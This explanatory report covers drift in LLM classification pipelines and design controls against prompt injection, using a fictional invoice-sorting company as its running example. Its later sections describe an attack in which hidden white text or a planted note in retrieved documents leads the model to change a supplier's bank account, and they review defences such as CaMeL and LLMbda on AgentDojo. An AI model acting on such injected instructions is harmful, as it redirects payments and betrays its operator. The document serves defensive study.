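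Models tend to follow the documents they receive, which makes retrieval work but also makes outdated documents harmful. The fictional company's template has the LLM apply the payment terms in the retrieved contract, which is sensible only if the contract is in force.

An old contract left in the store can still cause errors after the new one is added. *HoH* (2025) reports that outdated passages lowered accuracy and increased harmful outputs even when the system also retrieved current ones. Retrieving only outdated passages was worse than retrieving no relevant passages. The company should remove expired contracts or mark them clearly. Marking may help, because Ahmed and colleagues found that information about when a document was valid directly affected the models' decisions.

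Retrieval can still be worthwhile when some stored documents are outdated. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly by itself and 98% with a current document. Suppose also that an outdated document makes it miss 35% of the questions it would have answered correctly by itself, which lowers its accuracy to 52%. Retrieval then raises average accuracy as long as fewer than about 39% of the retrieved documents are outdated. But this calculation doesn't apply to the merchant's payment terms, which weren't in the model's training data. The store is the only source for those terms, and an expired contract can lead the model to give a confident wrong answer instead of reporting that it has no answer.

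Retrieval also doesn't help when nothing prompts the system to look up the outdated fact. *LLMLagBench* warns that a model can rely on old information implicitly when it reasons or chooses a category. For example, if a country raises its sales tax, the LLM might treat the new rate on an invoice as suspicious and send it to the disputes queue. The e-mail doesn't ask about tax rates, so the search may return the merchant's contract and nothing about the change.

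### When the provider changes the model

Operators usually access a hosted model through an endpoint, a network address where their software sends requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that the provider can change the model's parameters, safety policies or serving software without changing the endpoint.

In the best-known early measurement, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The average length of GPT-4's answers dropped from 638 characters to 4 because the June version no longer wrote out its reasoning when the prompt asked for it.

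The first version of the study tested only primes and found a much larger fall in accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of that first version, argues that the test measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Models acquire their abilities mainly in initial training, while later fine-tuning changes how they respond. When the critics tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", a change that would appear as a large drop in accuracy on a test containing only primes.

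The revised study supports this account of the June version, which called 99.7% of the numbers composite and so got about half of them right. The March version's 84.0% accuracy is harder to explain as guessing. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must also have recognised about 70% of the composites. The findings probably differ because the two groups tested different numbers. Chen and colleagues picked composites at random, and more than half of the composites in their range are even. The critics excluded every number with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently spot easy composites without doing the longer checks.

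The critics are therefore right that the test doesn't show a loss of mathematical ability, but the June version had still stopped doing something useful. The distinction matters to an operator mostly when choosing a fix, because a new prompt may restore a lost behaviour but not a lost ability. Until someone finds that prompt, the pipeline fails either way, as the critics acknowledge. Chen and colleagues also found more formatting mistakes in the June versions' code, and such mistakes can break a parser.

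### Faults in the provider's software

The model's outputs can also get worse by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software and servers that ran Claude in August and September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and initially affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sharply increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

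In late August a second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third came from a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip, and could make the software discard the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed the third fault only for Claude Haiku 3.5 but suspected that it had affected other models too.

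At a rate of 0.8%, the routing fault would have affected about 80 of the fictional company's 10,000 monthly messages if it occurred at random. But a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so one customer could have received many bad answers and another none. The rate also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

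Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because they were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could examine. User complaints eventually led to the investigation. The post-mortem is unusually detailed, but it is the provider's own account, and it gives the share of requests affected but not the number of wrong answers.

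Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in Claude Code's quality in spring 2026 to three changes. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no problem with that instruction, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

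Anthropic says these changes did not affect its API, which other companies' software uses to call the model directly. A pipeline that used only the API would not have been affected, but one built on Anthropic's agent toolkit might have been. Some outside evidence supports the decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code first. Anthropic's account matches the symptoms she reported, though it doesn't confirm all of her claims.

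### Does a fixed version stay fixed?

Many providers let operators choose a fixed version of a model. This prevents unannounced upgrades, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the faults of August 2025, which were in the serving software. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares outputs collected about seven weeks apart from one fixed version of Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the low reasoning setting, the visible reasoning shrank from 279 characters to none. The effect of the order in which options appeared roughly halved, and the model began to refuse two questions about veterinary matters. The effect of reversing the verb in a question didn't change, so an operator who tracked only that measure would have concluded that the model was stable.

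*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives a rough idea of how common such changes are. The researchers sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of a single output token. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints (about 15% of those tracked). The providers did not confirm these changes, so some may be false alarms. Others may have altered the probabilities but changed only a few borderline answers.

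*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked how well GPT models performed over 18 months on one task, predicting an electrical property of materials. Performance shifted sharply within a day when an endpoint changed in November 2024. The researchers suggest that open models may be better for applications that need long-term stability, because the operator can store the parameters and keep them unchanged.

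A newer version may also be worse for a particular job. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines five version changes in models that grade essays, and each one made the grading noticeably harsher or more lenient. Agreement with human graders rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6. If a company uses an LLM to score its pipeline, updating that LLM could therefore change the scores.

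User complaints are weaker evidence of decline. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that rising standards can make an unchanged model look worse. Unchanged models were also hard to find in its data, where only 8 of 40 supposedly frozen models kept a stable answer length. Some of the largest changes were in open models with fixed parameters, so the serving software, or differences in the questions that the analysis didn't fully control for, must have contributed.

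### Commercial pipelines over several years

None of these studies tracks one company's pipeline over several years and records which outputs were correct. WildChat's users had free access to a chatbot, the medical and legal studies used fixed sets of questions, and the post-mortems describe a provider's service, not its customers' systems. These sources therefore provide no basis for estimating how much accuracy a typical invoice pipeline loses in a year.

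*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that they surfaced only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, often weeks or months later. The figure deserves little weight. The incidents include Britain's Post Office Horizon scandal, which involved faulty accounting software and no LLM. Public records also over-represent failures that ended in court or drew a regulator's attention, and they can't include failures that nobody has noticed.

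Providers' published evaluations don't supply the missing information either. *Silent Updates* (2026) explains that after an update, customers may receive a different model from the one the published documents describe.

Even a company with good records may struggle to tell why accuracy changed, because its suppliers, rules, contracts and model may all change over a year. If a model update raises accuracy by three points while expired contracts lower it by three, the monthly average stays flat. The company might then discover the expired contracts only when a supplier complains about a late payment.

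## How can a decline be detected before it does harm?

Messages in a live pipeline don't come with correct answers, so the fictional company knows which queue the LLM picked for each message but not whether it was the right one unless somebody checks. Some errors surface quickly, such as when a clerk forwards a misplaced dispute. But a payment reminder filed among the new invoices may go unnoticed until the supplier complains weeks later. If the company relies on complaints, it will therefore detect a decline late and underestimate its size.

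Banks have the same problem with credit scores. If a bank lends to 100 people who each have a 5% chance of defaulting within a year, it expects five defaults but has to wait a year to count them, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). In the meantime, it can check whether current customers resemble those in the data behind the model. The operator of an LLM pipeline can compare its inputs in the same way. It can also pay people to label a sample of outputs, or rerun a fixed set of test messages with known answers. These checks detect different changes:

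| Change | Comparing inputs | Labelling a sample | Fixed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier adopts a new invoice layout | Often | Yes | No |
| The company changes a sorting rule | No | Yes, if labellers know the new rule | No, until someone updates the answers |
| A contract in the document store expires | No | Yes, if labellers check the contract | Only if the test uses the live store and current answers |
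| The provider alters the model | No | Yes, but slowly | Yes |

### Comparing inputs

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts items into $k$ groups, with $q_j$ as group $j$'s share in a reference period and $p_j$ as its share now:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (q_j - p_j)\,\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}.$$

No term can be negative, so a rise in one group never cancels a fall in another. Suppose, for simplicity, that the company has only four queues:

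| Queue | Share before | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| D | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.098 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The company therefore gets no warning. But if the LLM is 95% accurate in queues A to C and 60% accurate in D, overall accuracy has fallen from 91.5% to 88%, which means 350 more misplaced messages a month. If the LLM were equally accurate in all four queues, the index would be the same but accuracy would not have fallen.

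The rule of thumb also ignores sample size, which matters because even unchanged mail produces slightly different shares from one batch to the next. With 100 messages spread over eight equal groups, chance would push the index above 0.1 roughly one time in five. With 10,000 messages in four groups, chance would rarely push it above 0.001, so 0.098 is overwhelming evidence that the mix has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to find a suitable limit by drawing many random batches from the old shares, computing the index for each, and taking the value that only 5% of them exceed.

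That limit can be too sensitive for a large operation. In one of their examples, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard statistical test rejects the hypothesis of no change. They also discuss a measure that takes the largest relative change in any group and lets the operator set the limit. Queue D has doubled, a relative change of 100%, which would be easy to notice. But very small groups can easily trigger this measure. Small groups are also a problem for the PSI, which becomes infinite if a group is empty in one of the two periods.

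A more basic problem is that the company knows only the queues the LLM picked. Suppose the LLM puts 40% of D's messages into A and makes no other mistakes. The recorded share of D then rises only from 6% to 12%, and the index is about 0.05 instead of 0.098. It is safer to group messages by something that doesn't depend on the LLM, such as the sender's country, the file type or the software that produced the invoice.

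Free text has no obvious groups, but software can create them by converting each message into an embedding, a vector like those used in retrieval, and grouping similar vectors. MAUVE, the similarity score that Seegmiller and Preum used, compares how two collections are spread over such groups. It measures each collection against mixtures of the two, so a group that is empty in one collection doesn't make the result infinite. A low score can mean that new kinds of message have appeared or that old kinds have vanished.

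A MAUVE score has to be compared with the score to expect without drift. Seegmiller and Preum estimated that baseline by comparing 72 pairs of random samples, and a company could do the same by splitting last year's mail at random. They also tried perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, but it separated real shifts from random samples less clearly than MAUVE did. Their results for user groups showed that even a good measure of difference doesn't reliably predict the damage, so an alarm from PSI or MAUVE is mainly a reason to look at the messages in the groups that have grown.

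### Labelling a sample of outputs

If clerks label $n$ randomly chosen messages and find an error rate of $e$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}.$$

With 400 labelled messages and a measured error rate of 5%, the margin of error is 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. At a minute per message, the labelling takes less than seven hours. Halving the margin would require 1,600 messages.

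Noticing a fall is harder than estimating a level. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, derives the smallest drop that a sample can reliably reveal. If accuracy falls from a known level $a_0$ to $a_1$, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, then an 80% chance of detection requires

$$a_0 - a_1 \;\ge\; \frac{1.64\sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

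A sample of 400 can reveal a drop of about 3.7 points from 91.5%. The fall to 88% is slightly smaller, and the company would miss it nearly one month in four. Pooling two months' samples raises the chance of detection from 77% to 95%, but by then the company has misplaced another 350 messages. Checking more often without labelling more messages doesn't solve this, because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

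A random sample also contains few messages from small queues. A queue with a tenth of the mail would supply about 40 of the 400 messages. If 60% of those were right, the margin of error for that queue would be 15 points. Labelling 100 messages from each of four queues would reduce it to about 10 points, and the company could still calculate overall accuracy by weighting each queue by its share of the mail.

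The clerks should choose a queue before they see the LLM's choice, since they may simply agree with a plausible answer. They also need the current rules. If nobody tells them that reminders about disputed invoices now go to the disputes queue, they will mark the LLM's outdated choices as correct. An LLM could do the labelling more cheaply, but updates to that LLM could shift the scores.

### Fixed tests and model updates

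A regression test reruns old cases to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. The messages and the correct answers stay the same, so any change in the results must come from the model, the template, the surrounding software or random variation.

Testing both versions on the same messages is also more precise than using a separate sample for each. Suppose an update changes 40 of 1,000 test answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93%. With separate samples of 1,000, the margin of error would be about 2.1 points, and the fall could be chance. With the same messages, only the 60 changed answers count toward the margin, which is about 1.5 points, less than the fall. The 40 new errors may also share a cause, such as one supplier's layout, that the company can fix.

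The best time to run the test is before the update takes effect. With a pinned (fixed) version, the company can test the replacement while the old version keeps working. Even pinned versions can change, so a low-effort way of noticing changes is useful.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how to detect a change in a model by finding prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most probable next token. If the model always picks the most probable token, its output on these prompts varies between the two. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the output settles on one token. These prompts are an extreme case of the borderline message whose label flips after a slight rewording.

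The researchers queried 53 endpoints every day for 23 days, using at most five such prompts and sampling each three times, and found lasting changes at eight endpoints. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The endpoints were mostly inexpensive, so the share that changed may differ among the leading commercial models.

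*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints in the earlier test that recorded token probabilities, and 34 of its 37 suspected changes affected open models. An open model therefore offers stability only if the operator runs it or trusts the company that does. Both methods show that a model has changed but not whether it has become worse at sorting mail, so it makes sense to use them to trigger the slower regression test.

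*Test Before You Deploy* proposes a way to decide whether to deploy an update. The operator writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements, and groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A compatibility gate blocks the update if any group's results miss that group's threshold. For a coding assistant, the example thresholds are a pass rate above 95% for complex database code, 100% for valid formatting and no security violations. The invoice company might accept 95% accuracy on ordinary sorting but require a valid queue name every time and no unauthorised requests to change a bank account.

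Separate thresholds prevent a gain in one group from hiding a loss in another. In a small trial with seven Claude models and 25 prompts, database and login functions stayed stable while structured output often broke. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python, and another wrapped its output in objects that the prompt hadn't requested. One function passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next, under the same model name. The researchers suspect that the provider made an unannounced change, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so random variation could also explain the failure.

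The researchers chose their thresholds by intuition, and even a strict threshold provides little assurance if the test is short. If an LLM passes all $n$ independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, which is 11% for 25 tests and 1% for 300. The gate can block an update only if the operator controls when it happens. If the provider has already changed the model, the gate can only raise an alarm, and the company needs something else to switch to.

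### Signals that fail to warn

Labels are expensive, so a decline would be easier to detect if the LLM's outputs became visibly erratic when accuracy fell. Şenol tested whether this happens in long conversations where models tracked a changing state, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, over 100 turns. A solver supplied the exact answer at every turn, so the study could compare real accuracy with signals that need no answer key.

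One signal was coherence, the absence of contradictions between consecutive steps of the model's reasoning. Another was stability, the similarity of several replies to the same prompt. For GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Accuracy fell sharply, but stability rose and coherence fell only slightly. In a separate experiment with short maths problems, keeping GPT-4o-mini's earlier replies in the prompt lowered its success rate from 90% to 69%. When Şenol later ordered those results into a stream that switched from one condition to the other, both coherence and stability rose after the switch, probably because a model can adopt a wrong running total and then reason consistently from it.

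Automatic drift detectors also did poorly. In the long conversations, accuracy began to fall at the first turn, before a detector could establish a baseline for normal performance. Even in simulations with a healthy starting period, detectors reliably caught only drops of about 50 points when they used a single conversation, but they caught drops of 10 points when they pooled 18 conversations. A company that installs a monitor after a decline has begun will also lack a healthy baseline, because its reference period will already contain the errors.

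The invoice pipeline handles each message separately, so it shouldn't have this particular collapse. The models tested were also fairly old or small, and the stability figures for the long conversations come from GPT-4o-mini alone. The study is still good evidence that consistency shouldn't be used as a measure of accuracy. If the LLM applies an expired 60-day payment term to every invoice from the paper merchant, its answers will be consistent but wrong.

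Uncertainty, another possible signal, did little to reveal outdated facts in one study. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested detection methods on 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. It scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen fact that has changed since training above one that hasn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Existing methods, including entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 across six open models.

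Outdated answers had higher average entropy than stable, correct ones, but the overlap was large. A screen set at the 80th percentile of entropy let through 55% of the outdated answers, and 31% of them were more confident than the median correct answer. A model can confidently name a former prime minister as the current one because its training data supported that answer.

The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as its input:

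$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the vector at one layer as the model begins its answer, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on facts that were not in its training data.

This is surprising, since a model's parameters can't contain news from after its training. The probe may have partly learned which kinds of fact tend to change. Coaches, for example, lose their jobs more often than companies change owners. Elbadry and colleagues argue against this explanation by testing two models on identical prompts about facts that changed between the models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff nearly always got the higher score, which is fairly strong evidence that the probe's score depends on the model as well as the question. But each model had its own probe,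 trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the test doesn't fully exclude learned patterns in the questions.

The invoice company probably couldn't use the probe. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, which providers of hosted models don't normally give. The researchers also tested it only on models with up to 9 billion parameters and on four types of public fact. Ordinary software can instead list all the company's contracts whose end dates have passed.

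### Why an ordinary-looking attack gets through

Drift monitors compare populations of messages, so they can miss a theft that takes only one. Suppose a thief copies a genuine invoice from the paper merchant and changes the account number. If the fake invoice joins 10,000 other messages and falls in a group that holds a tenth of them, it changes the PSI by less than one ten-millionth. Even 100 such invoices would leave the PSI below 0.001, which is a hundredth of the usual warning level.

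MAUVE would do no better, because the forged invoice differs from a real one by a few digits and its embedding would be almost the same. A check for unusual individual messages might catch an e-mail padded with a romance novel, but the thief has good reason to make the message look ordinary. An attacker could also change the mix of messages so gradually that comparing each month only with the previous one would not raise an alarm.

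A monthly audit of 400 messages has a 4% chance of including one particular forgery. Even if it does, the clerk may mark the LLM's classification as correct, because a message with a new account number does belong in the queue for changes to supplier details. A regression test wouldn't include the message. To stop the theft, the company has to verify the new account number with the merchant before changing the record, even if the month's statistics look normal.

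## Which design controls limit manipulation and its damage?

Statistics on a month's mail can't stop a single forged invoice, so protection against manipulation has to come from the design of the pipeline. The operator can clean the incoming text, mark it in the prompt, train the model to resist manipulation, or put checks and limits around the model. Some of these controls make a manipulated document less likely to change the output, while others limit the harm if it does.

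Suppose again that a pipeline processes $N$ messages a month, that a share $h$ of them is hostile, and that each hostile message succeeds with probability $p$. If a success costs $C$ on average, the expected monthly loss is

$$N \times h \times p \times C.$$

Cleaning, marking, training and detection lower $p$, which the operator can only estimate. A deterministic control, a safeguard that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs, mainly lowers $C$. Let $V$ be the set of outputs on which the software will act, counting a rejection as one of them. Then, in the notation used earlier for the worst case,

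$$\max_{d \in S} L(f(x_d)) \;\le\; \max_{v \in V} L(v).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the model or on the attacker's skill. The worst result is a misplaced message if $V$ contains only the eight queue names, but a stolen payment if it also contains "change this supplier's account to any number". The company can identify the worst result by going through the list, without testing any attacks.

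### Lowering the chance of success

The white text in the paper merchant's invoice is fairly easy to deal with, because the company can give the LLM only what a person would see. Software can draw each page as an image, run OCR on it and compare the result with the PDF's stored text. White letters appear in the stored text but not in the image. Searchable scans often contain an invisible copy of the words on the page, which would cause false alarms in a simple search for invisible text but passes this comparison because it matches the image. The company also doesn't have to rely on OCR to read account numbers, because the stored text supplies the digits and OCR confirms that they are visible.

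Cleaning the input forces the thief to use visible text, but that is only a small obstacle at a company where nobody looks at most invoices.

The company should also record who wrote each document and how it knows who wrote it. A sender's name is weak evidence, because anybody can type one. A digital signature from the merchant's mail system is better, although a thief who broke into the merchant's mailbox would pass that check. The record has to stay with the text when it enters the document store. Otherwise the note the thief planted in March will look like ordinary correspondence when the search returns it in June. The record doesn't stop manipulation by itself, but several of the stronger controls depend on it.

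The operator can mark text in the prompt as coming from an outsider. David C mentions Microsoft research in which this made injection harder, and suggests that even putting the text between XML tags (labels that show where a passage begins and ends) can help. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested prompt and input defences on LLMs that help security staff interpret computer logs. Attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time on average with a naive prompt, 17.3% with a structured prompt, 13.2% with sanitised input and still 11.8% with a constrained prompt. The study's summarising tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so current models may do much better.

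Developers can also train a model to give the operator's instructions priority, as OpenAI did with the ranking of roles in its gpt-oss models. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* describes a related method from the University of California, Berkeley, called structured queries. Software converts the operator's prompt and the outside data into two special formats, and the developers train the model to treat them differently. In early tests, some attacks succeeded much less often, but the method doesn't stop every attack. An organisation also has to fine-tune its LLM to use the method, which the fictional company can't easily do with a model it rents.

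A detector is a separate program, often another model, that looks for attacks in the input or for their effects in the output. David C warns against detectors that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that detectors make attacks harder, since the attacker has to deceive both the detector and the main LLM, but offer no guarantee. If 2% of attacks succeed against the LLM and the detector misses 10%, only 0.2% get past both, provided that the two fail independently. More could get through if the two are similar models, because they may well fail on the same text.

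False alarms are the other difficulty. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest messages would produce about 100 false alarms a month at the fictional company. If hostile messages were as rare there as confirmed hidden commands in the filings of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, clerks would investigate about 1,500 false alarms for every real attack. The court's scanner raised far fewer false alarms, but it looked for hidden text, which has traits such as letter colour and size that set it apart, while an instruction written like ordinary business correspondence has no such traits.

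Adaptive attackers have defeated many filters and trained defences that performed well against fixed lists of attacks. Such controls are still worth having, because a lower $p$ means fewer losses, and safeguards sharply reduced attack success rates in Anthropic's browser tests. But the company shouldn't give the LLM a dangerous tool on the assumption that these controls will work.

### Privileges that drop with each document

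David C recommends that when an LLM processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* similarly concludes that the set of functions available to a model should change with the data it receives.

Let $A(w)$ be the set of actions that the company would allow person $w$ to take directly. If the prompt contains text by $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the rule permits only

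$$A(w_1) \cap A(w_2) \cap \dots \cap A(w_m),$$

the actions that every one of those people could take. Each new document can shrink this set but can't enlarge it.

Suppose the company lets the paper merchant check the status of its own payments, but lets strangers only send messages for sorting. While the LLM processes a genuine e-mail from the merchant, the software can offer it the tool that looks up the merchant's payments. If the search then adds the thief's note to the prompt, the software must withdraw that tool, because the prompt now includes a stranger's text. Withdrawing the tool also works against notes that no detector would recognise, but only if the company has kept a reliable record of who wrote them.

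If the rule is applied strictly, the company's LLM should not have the account-changing tool. Every message the LLM sorts comes from outside, and even the real merchant only has the right to request changes to the company's records, so the LLM should only be able to pass on a request.

Restricting the list of tools isn't always enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can only search for files and move them. Together, these harmless-looking commands can put a confidential file on a public network drive. The limits therefore have to cover what the model can do with each tool. For the fictional company, the tool for moving messages should work only on the message the LLM is processing and only between the eight queues.

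### CaMeL, step by step

Some tasks need both untrusted text and a powerful tool. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, splits such a task so that no single model has access to both. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes it as a refinement of Willison's dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work and requests tool calls without processing the untrusted text directly, which is left to a quarantined model that can't call tools.

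Suppose an employee asks the system to sort the next message and to update the supplier's record if the supplier has changed banks. That message is the merchant's invoice containing the thief's white text.

1. Planning. The privileged model receives the employee's request and a list of tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program:

```
message = next_message()
queue = quarantined("Which of the eight queues?", message)
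move(message, queue)
if queue == "changes to supplier details":
    account = quarantined("What is the new account?", message)
    set_account(message.supplier, account)
```

2. Extraction. An interpreter, a piece of ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The quarantined model receives the invoice, white text included, and may well be fooled. It returns "changes to supplier details" and then the thief's account number. It has no tools, so it can do nothing more.
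3. Labelling. The interpreter attaches labels to values to show where they came from. The message came from outside, so its label is "untrusted", and everything computed from it inherits that label. If $\ell(a)$ is the set of labels on $a$, then
$$\ell(g(a, b)) = \ell(a) \cup \ell(b)$$
for any calculation $g$ that combines $a$ and $b$.
4. Checking. The developers give each sensitive tool a policy on which labels its inputs may carry. In this example, the tool that moves messages accepts untrusted values because a misplaced message does little harm. The tool that changes accounts doesn't, so the interpreter refuses the call and the merchant's record stays the same.

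The interpreter blocks the call without needing to recognise the white text as an attack. It would also block the call if the account number were printed in black in the usual place on the invoice, or if the merchant really had changed banks. In that last case, someone else would have to make the change.

Labels have to apply to decisions based on labeled data, as well as to the data itself. Garby and colleagues describe a program that e-mails an outsider only if a customer's bank balance is above some threshold. The e-mail's text contains no secret, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL blocks the e-mail because the decision to send it depended on secret data.

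Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. When a program skips a step, CaMeL doesn't label the values that step would have changed, even though an unchanged value can also reveal information. CaMeL also restarts failed programs in a loop that its label tracking doesn't cover, so repeated refusals can gradually leak a secret. Both gaps concern confidential data more than redirected payments, but they show that a deterministic control can have bugs.

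Their own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every value carries labels. They proved, with a proof that a computer has checked, a property called noninterference. Roughly, if $t$ is the trusted input and $u$ and $u'$ are any two untrusted inputs, then

$$P(\text{trusted results} \mid t, u) = P(\text{trusted results} \mid t, u'),$$

leaving aside whether the program finishes at all. The thief can write anything in the invoice without changing the probability of any trusted result. The proof assumes that developers have labelled every source correctly and put a check in every sensitive tool. If the company labels its past correspondence as trusted, the note from March counts as trusted too.

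### How much usefulness do these designs cost?

In the AgentDojo benchmark, agents carry out everyday tasks while some of the data contains an attacker's instructions. Its banking section combines 16 tasks with nine attacks each, for 144 pairs. Garby and colleagues used it to test Randori, an agent they built in LLMbda, and reran CaMeL for comparison.

They sorted the pairs by whether a plan written for the user's task could help the attacker. In 97 of the 144 it generally couldn't. For example, an attacker who wants to send money fails if the user asked only for a summary of recent transactions, because the plan contains no payment. In the other 47 the plan already contained the tools the attacker needed, as in the invoice example, so the defense depended entirely on the label checks. A high overall score on this benchmark can therefore be weak evidence that the checks work, because planning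 before reading outside text defeats about two-thirds of the attacks without them.

Even that protection can fail when the task is to open a file and follow its instructions precisely. On one such task, with CaMeL's policy checks off, the privileged model sometimes wrote a program that had a branch for each tool and would carry out whatever the file asked for. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose which tools the program called, which the plan was supposed to prevent.

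With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs (16 tasks, three times each), about half as many as with the checks off. Randori completed roughly twice as many as CaMeL did with its checks on, and attackers succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. It does this through endorsement, a command in the plan that explicitly accepts a piece of untrusted data as trusted. Without it, Randori couldn't do tasks such as paying a bill described in a file.

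Both successful attacks exploited that kind of task. The user asked the agent to open a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Blocking the agent from using the file would have stopped the theft but made the task impossible. The rate of two in 1,296 is also less precise than it looks, because the runs repeat the same pairs. Garby and colleagues calculate that even a perfect score on the 47 harder pairs would be compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

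Two other systems from 2026 also resisted almost all attacks in testing, though one also completed fewer ordinary tasks with its protections on. TypeGuard, which checks a generated program against security rules before running it, blocked all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's workplace-messaging section, according to Garby and colleagues. It completed 15 of 21 ordinary tasks without its policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TACIT, which also checks programs in advance, resisted all but one of 1,926 trials across four sections of the benchmark. The one failure was recorded because the scoring counted a verbatim quotation of outside text as a successful attack. The systems can be compared only roughly because the models, attacks and number of repetitions differed.

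A company probably wouldn't lose half of its automation, because the loss depends on how many tasks need to act on outsiders' text. Suppose 200 of the fictional company's 10,000 monthly messages ask for a change of supplier details. If the checks send all 200 to a clerk who spends five minutes on each, they add about 17 hours of work a month, and the other 9,800 messages go through as before. This example is a guess, and the measurements all come from a benchmark. Results from live business systems would be much better evidence of how much manual work these designs add.

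### Simpler patterns

Many pipelines don't need a program generator and a label for every value. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveys a wider family of defences that constrain an agent's actions by tracking information, by setting policies for tools, or by isolating the planner from outside data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an LLM has processed untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways of putting this into practice:

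| Pattern | How an invoice system could use it | What a hostile document can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The LLM turns an employee's request into one of a few fixed commands and never receives the results | Nothing through the LLM, which doesn't process the document |
| Plan, then execute | The LLM fixes its list of tool calls before opening any message | Change the inputs to those calls, such as an amount |
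| Map-reduce | A separate LLM call examines each invoice and returns a value in a fixed format | Falsify the value for its own invoice |
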